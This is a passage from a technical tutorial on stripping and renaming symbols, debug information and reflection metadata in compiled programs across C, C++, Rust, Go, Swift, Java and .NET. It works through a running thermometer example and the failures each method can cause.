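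Later work suggests that the leaks continue. Security Risk Advisors' *PDBlaster* (2020) aimed to analyse the paths on a larger scale. A detection rule for suspicious paths on MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, recorded 54 matches between July 2020 and January 2026. Hexacorn's *PDBs… from the the good sauce…* lists common paths from mostly clean files, which shows that ordinary software leaks information too. One path, with a count of 21,504, names a product and contains what looks like an employee's account name. None of these sources measures how often a path is enough to identify someone. File names can also reveal authorship to a model, and they distorted a study discussed later.

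### What removal costs

Stripping debug information passes the first two tests for nearly every program. The cost appears when something goes wrong. If Maria's program crashes inside `to_fahrenheit`, a debugger shows something like the first line below before stripping and the second line afterwards:

```
to_fahrenheit (c=21) at sensor.c:6
0x0000000000001169 in ?? ()
```

Maria can use the matching debug file to turn the address back into a function and a line number; otherwise she has to work from the machine code. Recompiling the source helps only if the new build places every instruction at the same address, so she has to keep one debug file for each version she releases. Performance profilers have the same problem, since they report time by function.

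Rewriting paths causes fewer problems. A debugger may fail to find the source file, but most debuggers let the user map the new path back to the old one. Rewriting does break programs that need the original path when they run, such as some tests that use `__FILE__` to find data files stored beside the source.

The table in the section `.eh_frame` is a kind of debugging record that usually has to stay. When a C++ program throws an exception, it unwinds the stack, which means it leaves the current function, then the function that called it, and so on until it reaches code that handles the error. For each range of instructions, the table describes where to find the return address and how to restore the saved registers. Rust uses the same kind of table to handle panics, and many profilers and crash reporters use it too. DWARF has a similar section, `.debug_frame`, which `strip` deletes because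 only debuggers use it.

A developer can force `strip` to delete `.eh_frame` too, and the program may seem fine at first. Suppose Maria rewrites her program in C++ so that it throws an exception when the thermometer is missing and catches it in `main` to print a message. Without the table, the program still works while the thermometer is plugged in. When the thermometer is missing, the program can't find the handler and aborts without printing the message. Her C version throws no exceptions and would run without the table, although crash reports would lose the chain of function calls.

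Removing the table would hide almost no readable text, because it consists of addresses, numbers and short codes such as "zR". But each entry gives the start and length of a piece of code, usually one function, so a reader can still see where most functions begin and end, even in a fully stripped program.

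## Removing symbol names without breaking linking

Deleting debug information doesn't break a program's connections to other files, but deleting symbol names may break them. The linker and the loader match a call in one file to a function in another by comparing names as text. A developer can safely delete a name only if no later step needs it.

### An object file, a program and a shared library

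Suppose Maria moves `to_fahrenheit` into a second file, `convert.c`, and drops the keyword `static` so that `main` can still call it. Compiling the two files produces two object files, and `nm` lists these symbols:

```
sensor.o                 convert.o
  U fgetc                  T to_fahrenheit
  U fopen
  T main
  U printf
  U puts
  U to_fahrenheit
```

The call in `sensor.o` has a gap where the address should be, and only the name `to_fahrenheit` identifies what belongs there. If Maria runs plain `strip` on `convert.o`, she deletes that name from the file that defines the function, and the linker stops with an "undefined reference" error. The option `--strip-unneeded` avoids this because it keeps the symbols that relocation needs. Private functions don't need their names even in an object file, because a relocation entry refers to a symbol by number and, as Sanmillan notes, a symbol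 record may have no name. A tool could therefore blank those names and the file would still link.

In the finished program, the linker has filled the gap with an address. Nothing needs the names `main` and `to_fahrenheit` any more, so Maria can delete the whole static symbol table.

Stripping one release does not help much if another release still has its names. In *Unstripping Stripped Binaries*, Ormandy describes patching 30-year-old stripped copies of the word processor WordPerfect until they ran again. He wanted function names for debugging and found an older version, built for a different processor, that the makers had apparently forgotten to strip. BinDiff, a tool that compares binaries, did "pretty well" at matching functions between the two versions, using clues such as the strings a function refers to and the pattern of calls between functions.

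A shared library has to keep more symbol names. If Maria turns `convert.o` into a library called `libthermo.so`, programs written later may call `to_fahrenheit`, and the loader will look for that name whenever one of them runs. The name is therefore in the library's dynamic symbol table, which stripping leaves in place.

### How the loader finds `puts`

Maria's program and the C library each contain the text "puts" in their own `.dynstr` section. The loader has to find the library's copy among many other names, and the C library examined in *How To Write Shared Libraries* (Drepper, 2006) had 2,027 symbols. To avoid comparing "puts" with every name, the loader first converts it into a number called a hash.

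Oracle's *gnu hash elf sections* describes the hash function that most Linux programs use. The function starts with 5,381 and, for each character, multiplies the current number by 33 and adds the character's code. The codes for p, u, t and s are 112, 117, 116 and 115.

```
p        5,381 × 33 + 112 =       177,685
u      177,685 × 33 + 117 =     5,863,722
t    5,863,722 × 33 + 116 =   193,502,942
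s  193,502,942 × 33 + 115 = 6,385,597,201
```

The function keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the result. Here that means subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296, which leaves 2,090,629,905.

The loader then searches the program and its libraries in a fixed order. glibc's *dl-lookup.c*, part of the GNU C library used by most Linux distributions, contains the code for this search. Suppose one of the libraries has a filter of 256 words, each 64 bits long, and 1,000 buckets. The loader takes these steps:

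1. **Check the filter.** For each exported name, the linker has set two bits in one word of the filter. Dividing the hash of "puts" by 64 gives 32,666,092 with remainder 17. The remainder of 32,666,092 divided by 256 selects word 236, and 17 is the number of the first bit. The second bit number comes from the same hash with some of its lowest bits dropped. If the file specifies ten, it is 30. If either bit is 0, the library does not export `puts`, and the loader goes on to the next library.
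2. **Find the bucket.** The linker has grouped the names into buckets by the remainder of their hash divided by the number of buckets. With 1,000 buckets, "puts" belongs in bucket 905.
3. **Walk the bucket.** The loader compares the hash with the stored hash of each name in the bucket. It ignores the lowest bit, which marks the end of the bucket.
4. **Compare the full text.** If the hashes match, the loader compares the names character by character. If the program asks for a particular version of the function, such as `GLIBC_2.2.5`, the loader normally compares the version names too.

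The filter and the stored hashes save time. Drepper estimated that in OpenOffice.org, an office suite with 144 shared libraries, each lookup took about 86 text comparisons on average with the older type of hash table and fewer than three with the newer one.

The last step is necessary because two names can have the same hash. Replacing a letter with the next one in the alphabet changes the hash by the same amount as raising the code of the next character in the name by 33, so lowering that code by 33 cancels the change. For example, "qTts" has the same hash as "puts" because q comes after p and the code for T is 33 below the code for u. The tutorial *ELF* works through a similar case, in which a search for "vLoun" reaches the stored name "umoun" and fails only when the loader compares the text.

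So Maria can't replace the name with its hash. The loader treats whatever is in her program as a name and computes a hash from it, so it would read the digits of 2,090,629,905 as a different name. If she overwrites "puts" with "qTts", which has the same hash, the text comparison fails and the loader reports "undefined symbol: qTts". She could change the C library's copy to match, but then every other program that imports `puts` would fail.

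A program can avoid this comparison by doing the search itself. Some Windows malware stores only hashes of the names of the functions it needs, hashes each name that a system library exports, and uses the functions whose hashes match. This removes the names from the malware, but they must remain in the library. An analyst can find out which functions the malware uses by hashing a list of known function names.

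Damaging a symbol name does not always cause an error. A program can mark a symbol as weak, which means the program can run without that symbol. If glibc's loader finds no definition for a weak symbol, it reports nothing and gives the program no address. Corrupting the name of a weak symbol can therefore turn off a feature without any warning.

### Mangled names in C++ and Rust

In C, a function's symbol is its name. Wood (2025) explains in *Switching to Rust's own mangling scheme on nightly* that this works only if no two functions in the same program share a name. C++ allows several functions with the same name if their arguments differ, so its compilers "mangle" names by adding enough information to tell the functions apart. According to a comment in GCC's source code, a mangled name can encode the name, scope, type and template arguments. A template is code from which the compiler generates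 a separate version for each type the programmer uses it with.

If Maria rewrote `to_fahrenheit` in C++ and put it in a namespace (a named group of functions and types) called `thermo`, its symbol would be `_ZN6thermo13to_fahrenheitEi`. A reader can decode this by hand using the rules in *Learn C++ Itanium Symbol Mangling*.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `_Z` | this is a mangled C++ name |
| `N` and `E` | start and end of a name inside a namespace or class |
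| `6thermo` | the namespace, with its length |
| `13to_fahrenheit` | the function, with its length |
| `i` | one argument of type `int` |

The command `nm -C` decodes the name and prints `thermo::to_fahrenheit(int)`. Compilers for Linux and Apple systems use this scheme. Microsoft's compiler uses a different one, which also records the return type and would produce `?to_fahrenheit@thermo@@YAHH@Z`.

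Mangled names can reveal a lot about a program. If a function takes an argument of a class called `PatientRecord`, that class name becomes part of the function's symbol. Drepper found many names over 120 characters long in the standard C++ library and reports that complicated projects can have names of more than 1,000 characters.

The linker and the loader compare mangled names as plain text without decoding them, so Maria can replace the whole symbol with `f1` as long as she does so in every file. If she only changes `thermo` to `x` and leaves the 6 in front of it, the files still link, but `nm -C` can no longer decode the name.

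Rust records somewhat different information. Rust (2026) announced in July that version 1.97 made a scheme called v0 the default for ordinary users. Rust's *v0 Symbol Format* gives the example `_RNvCs15kBYyAo9fc_7mycrate7example`, which decodes to `mycrate::example`. A crate is a unit of Rust code that the compiler processes at once, such as a library. The characters before `7mycrate` include an encoded number that distinguishes crates with the same name. The symbol contains no ordinary argument types, because Rust does not allow two functions with the same name in one module.

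Rust's newer scheme for naming symbols includes the types and constants that the compiler fills in for a generic function, Rust's counterpart to a C++ template. For example, one symbol in Rust's documentation decodes to `mycrate::example::<i32, 1>`, which shows that the program called `example` with an array of one 32-bit integer. The older scheme represented these details only by a hash, so the same source code can reveal more in its symbols when compiled with the newer scheme.

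Rust's compiler also has an experimental scheme called `hashed`, which replaces most of the path with a 64-bit hash but keeps the crate's name. Linking still works because the compiler writes the same hashed name into every file. The scheme requires unstable options, according to *unstable.hashed.stderr*, a file from the compiler's tests.

### Hiding names from other files

Most names in a shared library's dynamic symbol table may be there only because nobody hid them. ACCU, an association of programmers, points out that Windows libraries export only the names the programmer specifies, while the GNU linker exports everything by default. If `libthermo.so` has one function for other programs and 200 internal ones shared between its source files, it exports all 201 names.

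Maria can compile the library with `-fvisibility=hidden` and mark the one public function in the source code as an exception. Or she can give the linker an export list, which looks like this in the style of Qualcomm's *Shared Library Versioning*:

```
THERMO_1 {
  global: to_fahrenheit;
  local:  *;
};
```

The last entry hides every symbol that is not in the list. Their names then remain only in the static symbol table, where `strip` can delete them.

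If Maria hides a function that another program needs, the loader reports an undefined symbol. The GNU linker normally gives no warning or error when an export list contains a nonexistent name, so if she misspells `to_fahrenheit`, the library links but no longer exports the function. The same happens if she rewrites the function in C++ and forgets that its symbol name is now mangled. Comparing the output of `nm -D` before and after the change reveals both mistakes.

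Hiding a function can also change behaviour without causing an error. The loader normally uses the first definition it finds, so a user can replace an exported function by loading another library first. Some memory checkers work this way, so they cannot replace a hidden function.

### Linking everything into one file

If Maria compiles with `gcc -static`, the linker copies the parts of the C library that her program uses into the program. All calls then have addresses, so she can strip every symbol. The program still needs the operating system to open and read files, but it identifies those system calls by number. On 64-bit Linux for Intel and AMD processors, reading is system call 0.

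Static linking can remove names but also add other text, because the copied parts of the C library contain their own string literals, typically including messages such as "No such file or directory". Maria also has to link the program again to get security fixes made to the system's C library.

Some functions in the GNU C library load shared libraries even when a static program calls them. The function that looks up internet host names is one example, and the linker warns about it. A static program that calls such a function may fail on a computer with a different version of the C library.

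Fully static programs are mainly an option on Linux. Microsoft and Apple can change system call numbers between versions of their operating systems, so ordinary programs on those systems have to call the operating system through its shared libraries.

### Renaming consistently

Where a name has to exist but doesn't have to mean anything, Maria can replace it. The tool `objcopy` does this in object files:

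```
objcopy --redefine-sym to_fahrenheit=f1 sensor.o
objcopy --redefine-sym to_fahrenheit=f1 convert.o
```

This is mainly useful for object files that she gives to others and for shared libraries whose callers she also controls. In a finished program, `strip` would delete the name anyway.

If she forgets one of the files, the linker reports an undefined reference, which is easy to fix. A name collision can be harder to notice. Suppose a tool renames a function to `y1`, which is also the name of a function in C's math library. If another part of the program calls the library function, the linker may connect that call to the renamed function instead, and the program then calculates the wrong result.

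Names in shared libraries can collide in the same way. ACCU's *Working with GNU Export Maps* explains that the loader searches the libraries in order and that the symbol doesn't specify which library it should come from. A tool can avoid most collisions by starting all its new names with an unusual prefix.

Maria has to keep some names, because the system's start-up code calls `main` and her program has to request `puts` by a name that the C library exports. Object files compiled for link-time optimisation, which postpones much of the compiler's work until linking, contain an intermediate form of the code with its own copy of the names, and `objcopy` does not change that copy.

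Renaming symbols is much harder in a shared library that is already linked. According to Oracle, the library's dynamic symbol table must keep symbols sorted by hash bucket. A new name usually has a different hash and so belongs in a different bucket. The tool would have to rebuild the hash table, sort the symbols again and correct every relocation entry that refers to a symbol by its old index. Renaming the symbols in the object files and linking them again is simpler.

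### Importing by number on Windows

Windows allows a program to import a function by number. Each function that a library exports has a number called an ordinal. Maria can assign one in a file that she gives to the linker:

```
EXPORTS
  to_fahrenheit @1 NONAME
```

The library then exports the function without a name. A program that uses it contains only the library's file name and the number 1.

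If the next version of the library assigns number 1 to a different function, the Windows loader connects the program to the wrong function because it has no name to check. Maria therefore has to keep the numbers fixed as long as anyone uses the library. Microsoft doesn't guarantee fixed numbers for most system functions, so programs normally import those by name. Analysis tools contain lists that turn numbers back into names for well-known libraries with fixed numbers.

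ELF has no equivalent, but Linux had something similar before it adopted ELF. Drepper describes early Linux libraries in which each function had a permanent place in a table. Developers could add entries at the end but never remove one. The system was fast, but every library also needed its own fixed range of memory addresses, which a central authority had to assign.

### Lookups that the linker cannot see

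A program can also ask for a function by name while it runs. Suppose Maria wants to support other thermometers through plugins, which are shared libraries that her program loads when it needs them:

```c
void *plugin = dlopen("./usb.so", RTLD_NOW);
int (*read_sensor)(void) = dlsym(plugin, "read_sensor");
```

The name `read_sensor` is a string literal in the program and a symbol in the plugin. *ELF hash function may overflow* explains that the loader uses the same hash table for `dlsym` as for ordinary calls, but the linker doesn't connect the string to the symbol. If Maria renames only the symbol, the program links and starts normally, but the `dlsym` lookup fails. The program may crash, or continue without the thermometer if it treats plugins as optional.

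Running the program with the environment variable `LD_DEBUG` set to `symbols` can reveal this mistake. The loader then prints every name it looks up, including names passed to `dlsym`, but only for lookups that happen during that run. Setting `LD_BIND_NOW` doesn't reveal the mistake, because it only affects symbols listed in the relocation entries.

*Exposing and Hiding Symbols* notes that the program that loads a plugin usually determines which names the plugin must export. Some programs assemble the name from parts. For example, to import a compiled module called `sensor`, Python adds a prefix and looks for `PyInit_sensor`. The module has to export that name, even though searching Python's own binary for the full name would find nothing. If a plugin calls functions in the program that loads it, that program has to export their names too.

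Java programs use a similar lookup for native methods, which a programmer declares in Java but writes in a language such as C. For a method `read` in the class `Sensor` and the package `thermo`, Java looks for a C function called `Java_thermo_Sensor_read`. If a developer changes the name in only one of the two languages, Java reports an error when the program first calls the method.

The C library can avoid these long names by giving Java a table of methods and their addresses when it loads. It then needs to export only the start-up function `JNI_OnLoad`. But the table contains the method names as string literals, so they are still in the library.

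A Linux kernel module, such as a device driver, is an object file that the kernel finishes linking when it loads the module. The kernel needs the module's static symbol table for this, so plain `strip` makes the module unusable. The kernel's own installation command has an option to strip modules, which removes only debug information. Many modules also have a digital signature, which any later change to the file invalidates. A kernel that requires valid signatures will not load the changed module.

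### The names that have to remain

The table shows which names remain in Maria's original program on 64-bit Linux for Intel and AMD processors after she has stripped it completely.

| Names | Fully static program | Program that uses the shared C library |
|---|---|---|
| Her own functions | none | none |
| Functions it needs from the library | none | `fopen`, `fgetc`, `printf`, `puts` and the start-up function `__libc_start_main` |
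| Optional functions | none | `__gmon_start__` and a few others |
| Versions | none | `GLIBC_2.2.5` and usually a newer one |
| Library file | none | `libc.so.6` |
| Loader | none | `/lib64/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2` |

Both programs may also keep standard section names such as `.text`, which Maria can delete. The static program has no symbol names left, although messages in the copied C library code may include the names of some of its functions.

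In the other program, the required names belong to a library that Maria doesn't control, so she can't rename them. If the program also used `libthermo.so`, it would need the name `to_fahrenheit` too. She could remove that name by linking her own library statically and leaving only the C library shared.

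## Removing type, class and method names used while running

When Maria's program loads a plugin, it looks up one function by name. Many languages let a program look up its own types, fields and methods in a similar way, which is called reflection. A program can use reflection to create objects by class name, as in the earlier Java example, or to list an object's fields so it can save them. The type metadata that holds these names loads into memory with the program, so `strip` leaves it in place.

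C++ and Rust store type names for a few purposes, while Go and Swift store descriptions of many types. Objective-C and Java depend most on names, because even an ordinary method call in them uses the method's name.

### C++: casts and exceptions

Suppose Maria rewrites her program in C++ with a class `Sensor` and a more specific class `UsbSensor`. The operator `dynamic_cast` checks, while the program runs, whether a particular `Sensor` is a `UsbSensor`. For this check, the compiler stores a record for each class that has virtual functions, which are functions that a more specific class can replace. The record points to the class's mangled name, here `9UsbSensor`. According to a comment in GCC's source code, programs also use these records to look up an object's type and need them to match thrown exceptions to handlers.

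The option `-fno-rtti` turns off this run-time type information, but Microchip's *Rtti Option* explains that the compiler still generates it where exception handling needs it. If Maria's program throws an exception of class `SensorMissing`, that name stays in the binary. Casts from a specific class to a more general one still work, because the compiler can resolve them in advance. The compiler reports an error for casts that need the run-time information.

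Every file in the program needs the same setting. IBM's *-qrtti, -fno-rtti (-qnortti) (C++ only)* explains that the option changes the contents of the table a program uses to call virtual functions. Loosemore (2018), in *[doc, committed] document restrictions on mixing -fno-rtti and -frtti*, added a warning to GCC's manual about mixing settings. The saving is usually small. Robenko puts it at about 10 KB for programs that run on small devices without an operating system, where developers commonly turn off exceptions too.

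Overwriting the names in a finished program is riskier than using the option. If two type records store their names at different addresses, the GNU C++ library normally compares the names as text to decide whether the types are the same. If Maria fills all the class names with zero bytes, every name becomes an empty string and the library treats all these types as the same. Suppose her program has a handler for `BatteryLow`, followed by one for `SensorMissing`. When the thermometer is missing, the `BatteryLow` handler catches the exception, and the program reports a low battery. Giving each class a different meaningless name avoids this, provided that all the libraries that exchange these types use the same replacements.

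### Rust: generated debug output

A Rust program cannot list the fields of its own types. But Rust programmers often write `#[derive(Debug)]` above a type, which makes the compiler generate code for printing its values. For a type called `Reading`, the output might be:

```
Reading { celsius: 21, battery_low: false }
```

The type name and both field names are string literals in the binary, although the linker normally drops them if the program never prints a `Reading`. Rust compares types by a number instead of a name, so this text is only for diagnostics unless another program reads the output.

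Maria can remove it by deleting the `derive` line and any code that prints the type. An experimental compiler option, `-Zfmt-debug=none`, makes all such output empty without changing the source, but her logs then no longer show the values either, and tests that check the printed text fail. The option does not affect Serde, a widely used Rust library that generates code for saving data, including the field names, to a file.

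### Go: names that survive stripping

The Go linker's options `-s` and `-w` remove the symbol table and debug information. They leave in place the table of function names used for crash reports and the type descriptions, which include the names of fields and methods. Go's standard library uses these descriptions to print values and to convert them to and from JSON, a text format for named values.

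Developers usually remove such names with garble, which some malware developers also use to hide their strings. It changes the source code just before compilation. Garble (2022) describes the tool's purpose as producing a binary that works as well as a normal one but contains as little information about the source as possible. According to a more recent copy of Garble's documentation, the tool replaces most of the developer's own names with hashes, replaces source positions with short hashed file names, and removes build and module information. The command `garble reverse` restores the original names in a crash report.

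Building with Garble takes about twice as long, according to its documentation, because Garble first compiles the program normally to analyse it. The option `-tiny` removes more names, but a program built with it exits without printing the chain of function calls when it panics, so `garble reverse` has little to restore.

Renaming causes trouble when the names also appear outside the program. If a type `Message` has a field `Command`, Go's JSON code by default looks for the key "Command" in its input, and a renamed field no longer matches. An early version of Garble's documentation reported this failure and gave a workaround:

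```go
var _ = reflect.TypeOf(Message{})
```

The line has no effect on the program's results, but garble detects it and keeps the type's names. The same documentation states that garble never renamed exported methods, which other packages can call, because interfaces and reflection might require them. A Go interface lists the methods that a type must have, and their names must match.

Numbers can sometimes replace the names. In Wails, a framework for desktop programs, the interface is a web page that calls Go methods. Wails' *Obfuscated Builds* describes a generated file that gives each of these methods a stable identifier, so the calls still work after garble has renamed everything. The developer must regenerate the file after adding, renaming or removing a method.

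### Objective-C and Swift

In Objective-C, Apple's older programming language, the call `[sensor readCelsius]` passes the object and the name `readCelsius` to a function that searches the object's class for a method with that name. So the binary contains the name of every method that it defines or calls this way. If a tool changes the name only where the method is defined, the program links and starts, then stops with an "unrecognized selector" error when it reaches the call.

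Consistent renaming works for methods that only Maria's code uses, but fails for methods that Apple's libraries call, such as `viewDidLoad`, which runs when a screen has loaded. Screen layout files can also contain the name of the method that a button calls. A tool cannot rename every method with a given name, because one class may use the name for a private method while another class inherits a method with that name from Apple.

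Swift, Apple's newer language, normally calls methods without looking up their names, but it stores the names and types of fields as reflection metadata. The compiler option `-disable-reflection-names` omits the names, and `-disable-reflection-metadata` omits the metadata. Swift's tests for version 6.1.3 still cover both options. In an older copy of the test, `-disable-reflection-names` removes the section that contains the reflection strings but keeps the records that refer to types.

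Both options apply to a whole module, a unit of code that the compiler builds together. SwiftUI, Apple's framework for user interfaces, needs the metadata to find the fields whose changes should update the screen, so a module with even one SwiftUI screen must keep the field names of all its other types. In *[Returned for revision] SE-0379*, reviewers considered a proposal to let developers choose individual types. They called it a clear improvement but sent it back because developers disagreed about making it the default.

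The reported savings are modest. A Facebook engineer wrote in *[Reflection] Selectively keep the reflection metadata* that omitting only the names saved several bytes. In *Pitch #3*, a developer reported that omitting all the metadata shrank a template for Vapor, a Swift web server framework, by about 6 per cent, from 32 MB to 30 MB. Another developer in the discussion estimated from this figure and his experience with Uber's apps that type metadata makes up 5 to 10 per cent of a binary.

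These options also leave names elsewhere. *Unable to remove types metadata and methods names from compiled binary* reports that a small test program still contained type and method names with both options and several others in use. The method names probably came from the symbol table, which only stripping removes, and Swift keeps type names in other records too. A reviewer in *SE-0379* doubted that removing reflection metadata would deter many people from analysing a program, because in his limited experience with Apple software he had mostly relied on the mangled function names.

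### Java and .NET: linking by name

A Java compiler produces bytecode, which is run by a program called a virtual machine. The compiled file contains the name of each class, field and method that the code uses, and the virtual machine looks them up by name when the program runs. Deleting the name `toFahrenheit` would therefore break ordinary calls as well as reflection. Changing it to `a` in the definition and in every call works, because the names only have to match.

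On Android, R8 handles this task. *Configure and troubleshoot R8 Keep Rules* (Pai and Weiss, 2025) describes it as a compiler that removes unused code and resources, shortens names and optimises the app. R8 normally writes a mapping file that pairs the new names with the old ones. Developers need this file to read crash reports, and anyone else who obtains it can undo the renaming.

Programs for .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages, also contain the names of their types, fields and methods and use them to connect one library to another. Microsoft's standard trimming tool removes unused code from an app and the libraries it depends on, according to Microsoft's *Prepare .NET libraries for trimming*. This also removes the names in that code, but the remaining code keeps its original names unless the developer uses a separate renaming tool.

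### A settings file that a new release misreads

Suppose Maria writes an Android app for her thermometer, with this class for its settings:

```java
class Settings {
    int alarmCelsius = 30;   // sound an alarm above this
    int minutes = 10;        // time between readings
}
```

The app saves the settings with Gson, Google's library for converting Java objects to and from JSON. Gson finds the field names by reflection and uses them as keys. If a user changes the values to 28 and 5, a test build without R8 saves the first line below. In release 1, R8 has renamed the fields to `a` and `b`, and the app saves the second line instead:

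```
{"alarmCelsius":28,"minutes":5}
{"a":28,"b":5}
```

Release 1 can read its own file, so Maria notices nothing wrong. For release 2 she adds a field called `correction`, the number of degrees to add to each reading, with a default of 0. *What if I use GSON serialization*, by Guardsquare, the maker of the similar tool ProGuard, warns that R8 and ProGuard both choose different names in every build by default. Suppose R8 now names the new field `a`.

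| Field | Name in release 1 | Name in release 2 | What the user saved | What release 2 loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `correction` | none | `a` | nothing | 28 |
| `alarmCelsius` | `a` | `b` | 28 | 5 |
| `minutes` | `b` | `c` | 5 | 10 (the default) |

The app now adds 28 degrees to every reading and sounds the alarm above 5 degrees, but shows no error message. If `correction` had been a true-or-false setting, Gson would have rejected the number 28 with an error.

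Even the default value of 10 can be lost. The class's constructor, the code that sets up a new object, sets this value, and R8 can remove a constructor if it finds no calls to it. According to Google's troubleshooting guide for Gson, the library may then create the object without running the constructor, which leaves `minutes` at 0. In other cases R8 makes the class abstract, and Gson stops with an error because it cannot create the object.

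Maria can prevent both problems with a keep rule, an instruction in R8's configuration file. This one adapts a rule from Android Developers' *Keep rule use cases and examples*:

```
-keepclassmembers class thermo.Settings {
    <init>();
    !transient <fields>;
}
```

The second line keeps the constructor that takes no arguments. The third keeps every field except those marked `transient`, which Gson does not save. In release 2, the rule keeps the names `alarmCelsius`, `minutes` and `correction`. R8 can still rename the class `Settings` and its methods.

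If the settings included a list of objects, Maria would also need `-keepattributes Signature`, which preserves the type of the objects in the list. According to a later version of Google's R8 documentation, R8's full mode keeps such information only for items that a keep rule covers. Android's Terminal app has similar rules for its `ConfigJson` class.

The rule does not repair files that release 1 has already saved, because their keys are still "a" and "b". A developer reported the same problem in noiling's *Remap proguard to access previous stored objects*, where adding exceptions only to the latest release did not help. Google's guide recommends giving each field a permanent key and listing the old one as an alternative:

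```java
@SerializedName(value = "alarmCelsius", alternate = "a")
int alarmCelsius = 30;
```

Maria can find the old keys in the mapping file for release 1. Reading the saved files becomes much harder if she has also published the faulty release 2. The key "b" then means `minutes` in files from release 1 and `alarmCelsius` in files from release 2, and Gson does not allow two fields to share a key. She would have to work out which release wrote each file before reading it.

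The annotation `@SerializedName` also separates the key from the field's name. Google's *R8 compatibility FAQ* explains that R8 can then rename the field safely, because Gson takes the key from the annotation. Android Developers' *R8/ProGuard Configuration Insights (Redundant Rules)* notes that Gson 2.11.0 and later include a rule that keeps fields with this annotation. The word "alarmCelsius" remains in the app, now as text in the annotation. To remove the word too, Maria can choose a meaningless permanent key such as "s1" before the first release.

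### Why tools miss some lookups

R8 and similar tools decide what to keep by analysing the code. Guardsquare (2026) explains that they recognise certain lookup patterns automatically. A call that contains the complete class name as a string literal is a simple case, since a tool can update the literal when it renames the class. But Maria's app could also choose its thermometer like this:

```java
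String kind = config.getProperty("sensor");   // the file says "Usb"
Class.forName("thermo." + kind + "Sensor");
```

The full name "thermo.UsbSensor" is in neither the source code nor the configuration file. R8 finds no use of the class `UsbSensor` and deletes it, so the lookup fails when a user plugs in a USB thermometer. No analysis of the code can find every such name, because a user might write the configuration file a year after Maria builds the app.

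R8 also cannot detect which Java methods the app's C code calls, so Android Developers recommend a keep rule for each method. In another of their examples, a library looks for an optional video module by name. If R8 has removed the module's class, the library catches the error, logs "Video tracking module not found. Skipping." and continues without the feature. The app appears to work, and only someone who expects the video data will notice that it is missing.

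Developers can avoid these failures by passing the class itself, as `UsbSensor.class`, instead of a string. R8 can then follow the reference and rename the class safely, although the constructor still needs a keep rule. Developers can also keep everything that might be needed, but this leaves far more text in the app. For example, a rule that keeps every class in Retrofit, a popular networking library, prevents R8 from shrinking any of it. Recent versions of Retrofit include narrower rules that make the broad one unnecessary.

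Trimming in .NET has the same weakness. Microsoft (2020) explained that the analysis finds types only where the code refers to them, and gave the example of a web framework that selects constructors by reflection. If the trimmer removes a constructor that the framework needs, the program crashes while running. Microsoft also lists plugins as incompatible with trimming, because the trimmer cannot determine what code they will need if they are not present during the build.

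The build tools can warn about code that trimming may break. Microsoft advises developers to remove the reflection if possible and to suppress a warning only as a last resort. A source generator can replace reflection by writing the necessary code during compilation. For JSON, the generated code refers to each field directly, so trimming does not break it. The JSON keys remain in the program as string literals.

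Developers can miss these failures if they test only the build they use for daily work, which often has no renaming or trimming. Google's guide requires developers who use Gson with such tools to test the processed app, and it recommends against using Gson on Android at all. Maria would have found her bug only by installing release 2 over release 1 and opening the old settings. Microsoft advises developers who use .NET MAUI, a framework for phone and desktop apps, to set full trimming in all builds so that the code behaves the same in each.

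### The Linux kernel's type records

Linux contains type metadata for use by programs that other people write. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can run small add-ons called BPF programs, which administrators use to monitor a computer. Many of them read the kernel's internal data, whose layout changes between versions. For example, the kernel's process record, `task_struct`, stores the process number in a field called `pid`. If developers insert a new field before `pid`, a BPF program that reads from the old position gets the wrong data.

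The BPF Type Format (BTF) solves this problem by storing the names and positions of the kernel's fields. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Type Format (BTF)*, the records for types and fields refer to their names by an offset into a shared string table, as ELF symbols do. Cylab's *A Byte-wise Understanding of eBPF CO-RE* explains that when a developer compiles a portable BPF program, the compiler records that a particular instruction reads, for example, the field `pid` of `task_struct`. On the user's computer, the library libbpf looks for the same names in the kernel's BTF and writes the correct position into the instruction.

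Nakryiko states in *BPF CO-RE (Compile Once – Run Everywhere)* that BTF can be up to 100 times smaller than DWARF, which makes it practical to keep in every kernel. Turning off `CONFIG_DEBUG_INFO_BTF` when building a kernel leaves BTF out. The kernel still starts and runs ordinary programs, but portable BPF programs that need its field positions cannot load unless the user supplies matching type records separately.

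Changing a name has a similar effect on the programs that use it. Kernel developers once renamed the `task_struct` field `state` to `__state`. If libbpf cannot find a field, it replaces the instruction that accesses it with an invalid one. The kernel then refuses to load the program and prints "invalid func unknown#195896080", which Nakryiko's *BPF CO-RE reference guide* calls "quite cryptic". The number, which libbpf puts in the invalid instruction, is bad2310 in hexadecimal, meant to resemble "bad relo", short for "bad relocation".

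A BPF program can support both versions of the kernel by checking which field name exists. Its source code then needs two definitions of `task_struct`, which C does not allow under one name. A developer can call the older definition `task_struct___old`, because libbpf ignores three underscores and anything after them in a type's name.

Such checks can also hide a failure. One of Nakryiko's examples reads `pid` if the field exists and otherwise uses −1. On a kernel where that field was renamed, the program would load without an error and report −1 for every process. A company that built both the kernel and all the BPF programs could rename fields consistently, but tools from anyone else would still contain the original names.

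### Deletion compared with consistent renaming

Deleting a name is suitable when only people read it. If the program compares the name or looks it up, renaming is safer because different items keep different names and references still match. Both deletion and renaming fail if someone outside the build relies on the original name.

| Names | Deletion | Consistent renaming |
|---|---|---|
| C++ classes | a compiler option, if the code needs no run-time casts; thrown types stay | works if names stay distinct and all libraries agree |
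| Rust debug output | works, but the output loses detail | possible in the source code |
| Go functions and types | partial, with `-tiny`; crash reports suffer | garble, except for names used outside the program |
| Objective-C methods | breaks calls | only for methods that Apple's code and layout files do not use |
| Swift fields | a compiler option for a whole module | possible in the source code |
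| Java classes and members | only together with unused code | R8 or ProGuard, with keep rules |
| .NET types and members | only together with unused code, by trimming | needs a separate tool |
| Linux kernel fields in BTF | stops portable BPF programs that need them | breaks BPF programs from other developers |

Renaming to one or two letters saves most of the space that deletion would, but it leaves more information for a reader. After R8 has renamed the classes and methods in Maria's app, a reader can still see that one class contains three whole numbers and that the app passes it to Gson. If the keep rule preserves the field names, the reader can also tell what the numbers mean. Names from Android and the Java library remain too, because R8 can't rename code that is already on the user's phone. For example, a call to Android's `MediaPlayer` shows that the app plays a sound, even if Maria's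 own method has become `a`.

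## Removing error messages and log formats

After Maria has stripped her program and renamed everything she can, it still contains "cannot open %s". No level of `strip` removes a string literal, because instructions refer to literals by address, and deleting one would move all the text after it. Suppose the compiler has stored the program's five literals in this order:

```
position   text              bytes, with the final zero
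       0   /dev/sensor0      13
      13   r                  2
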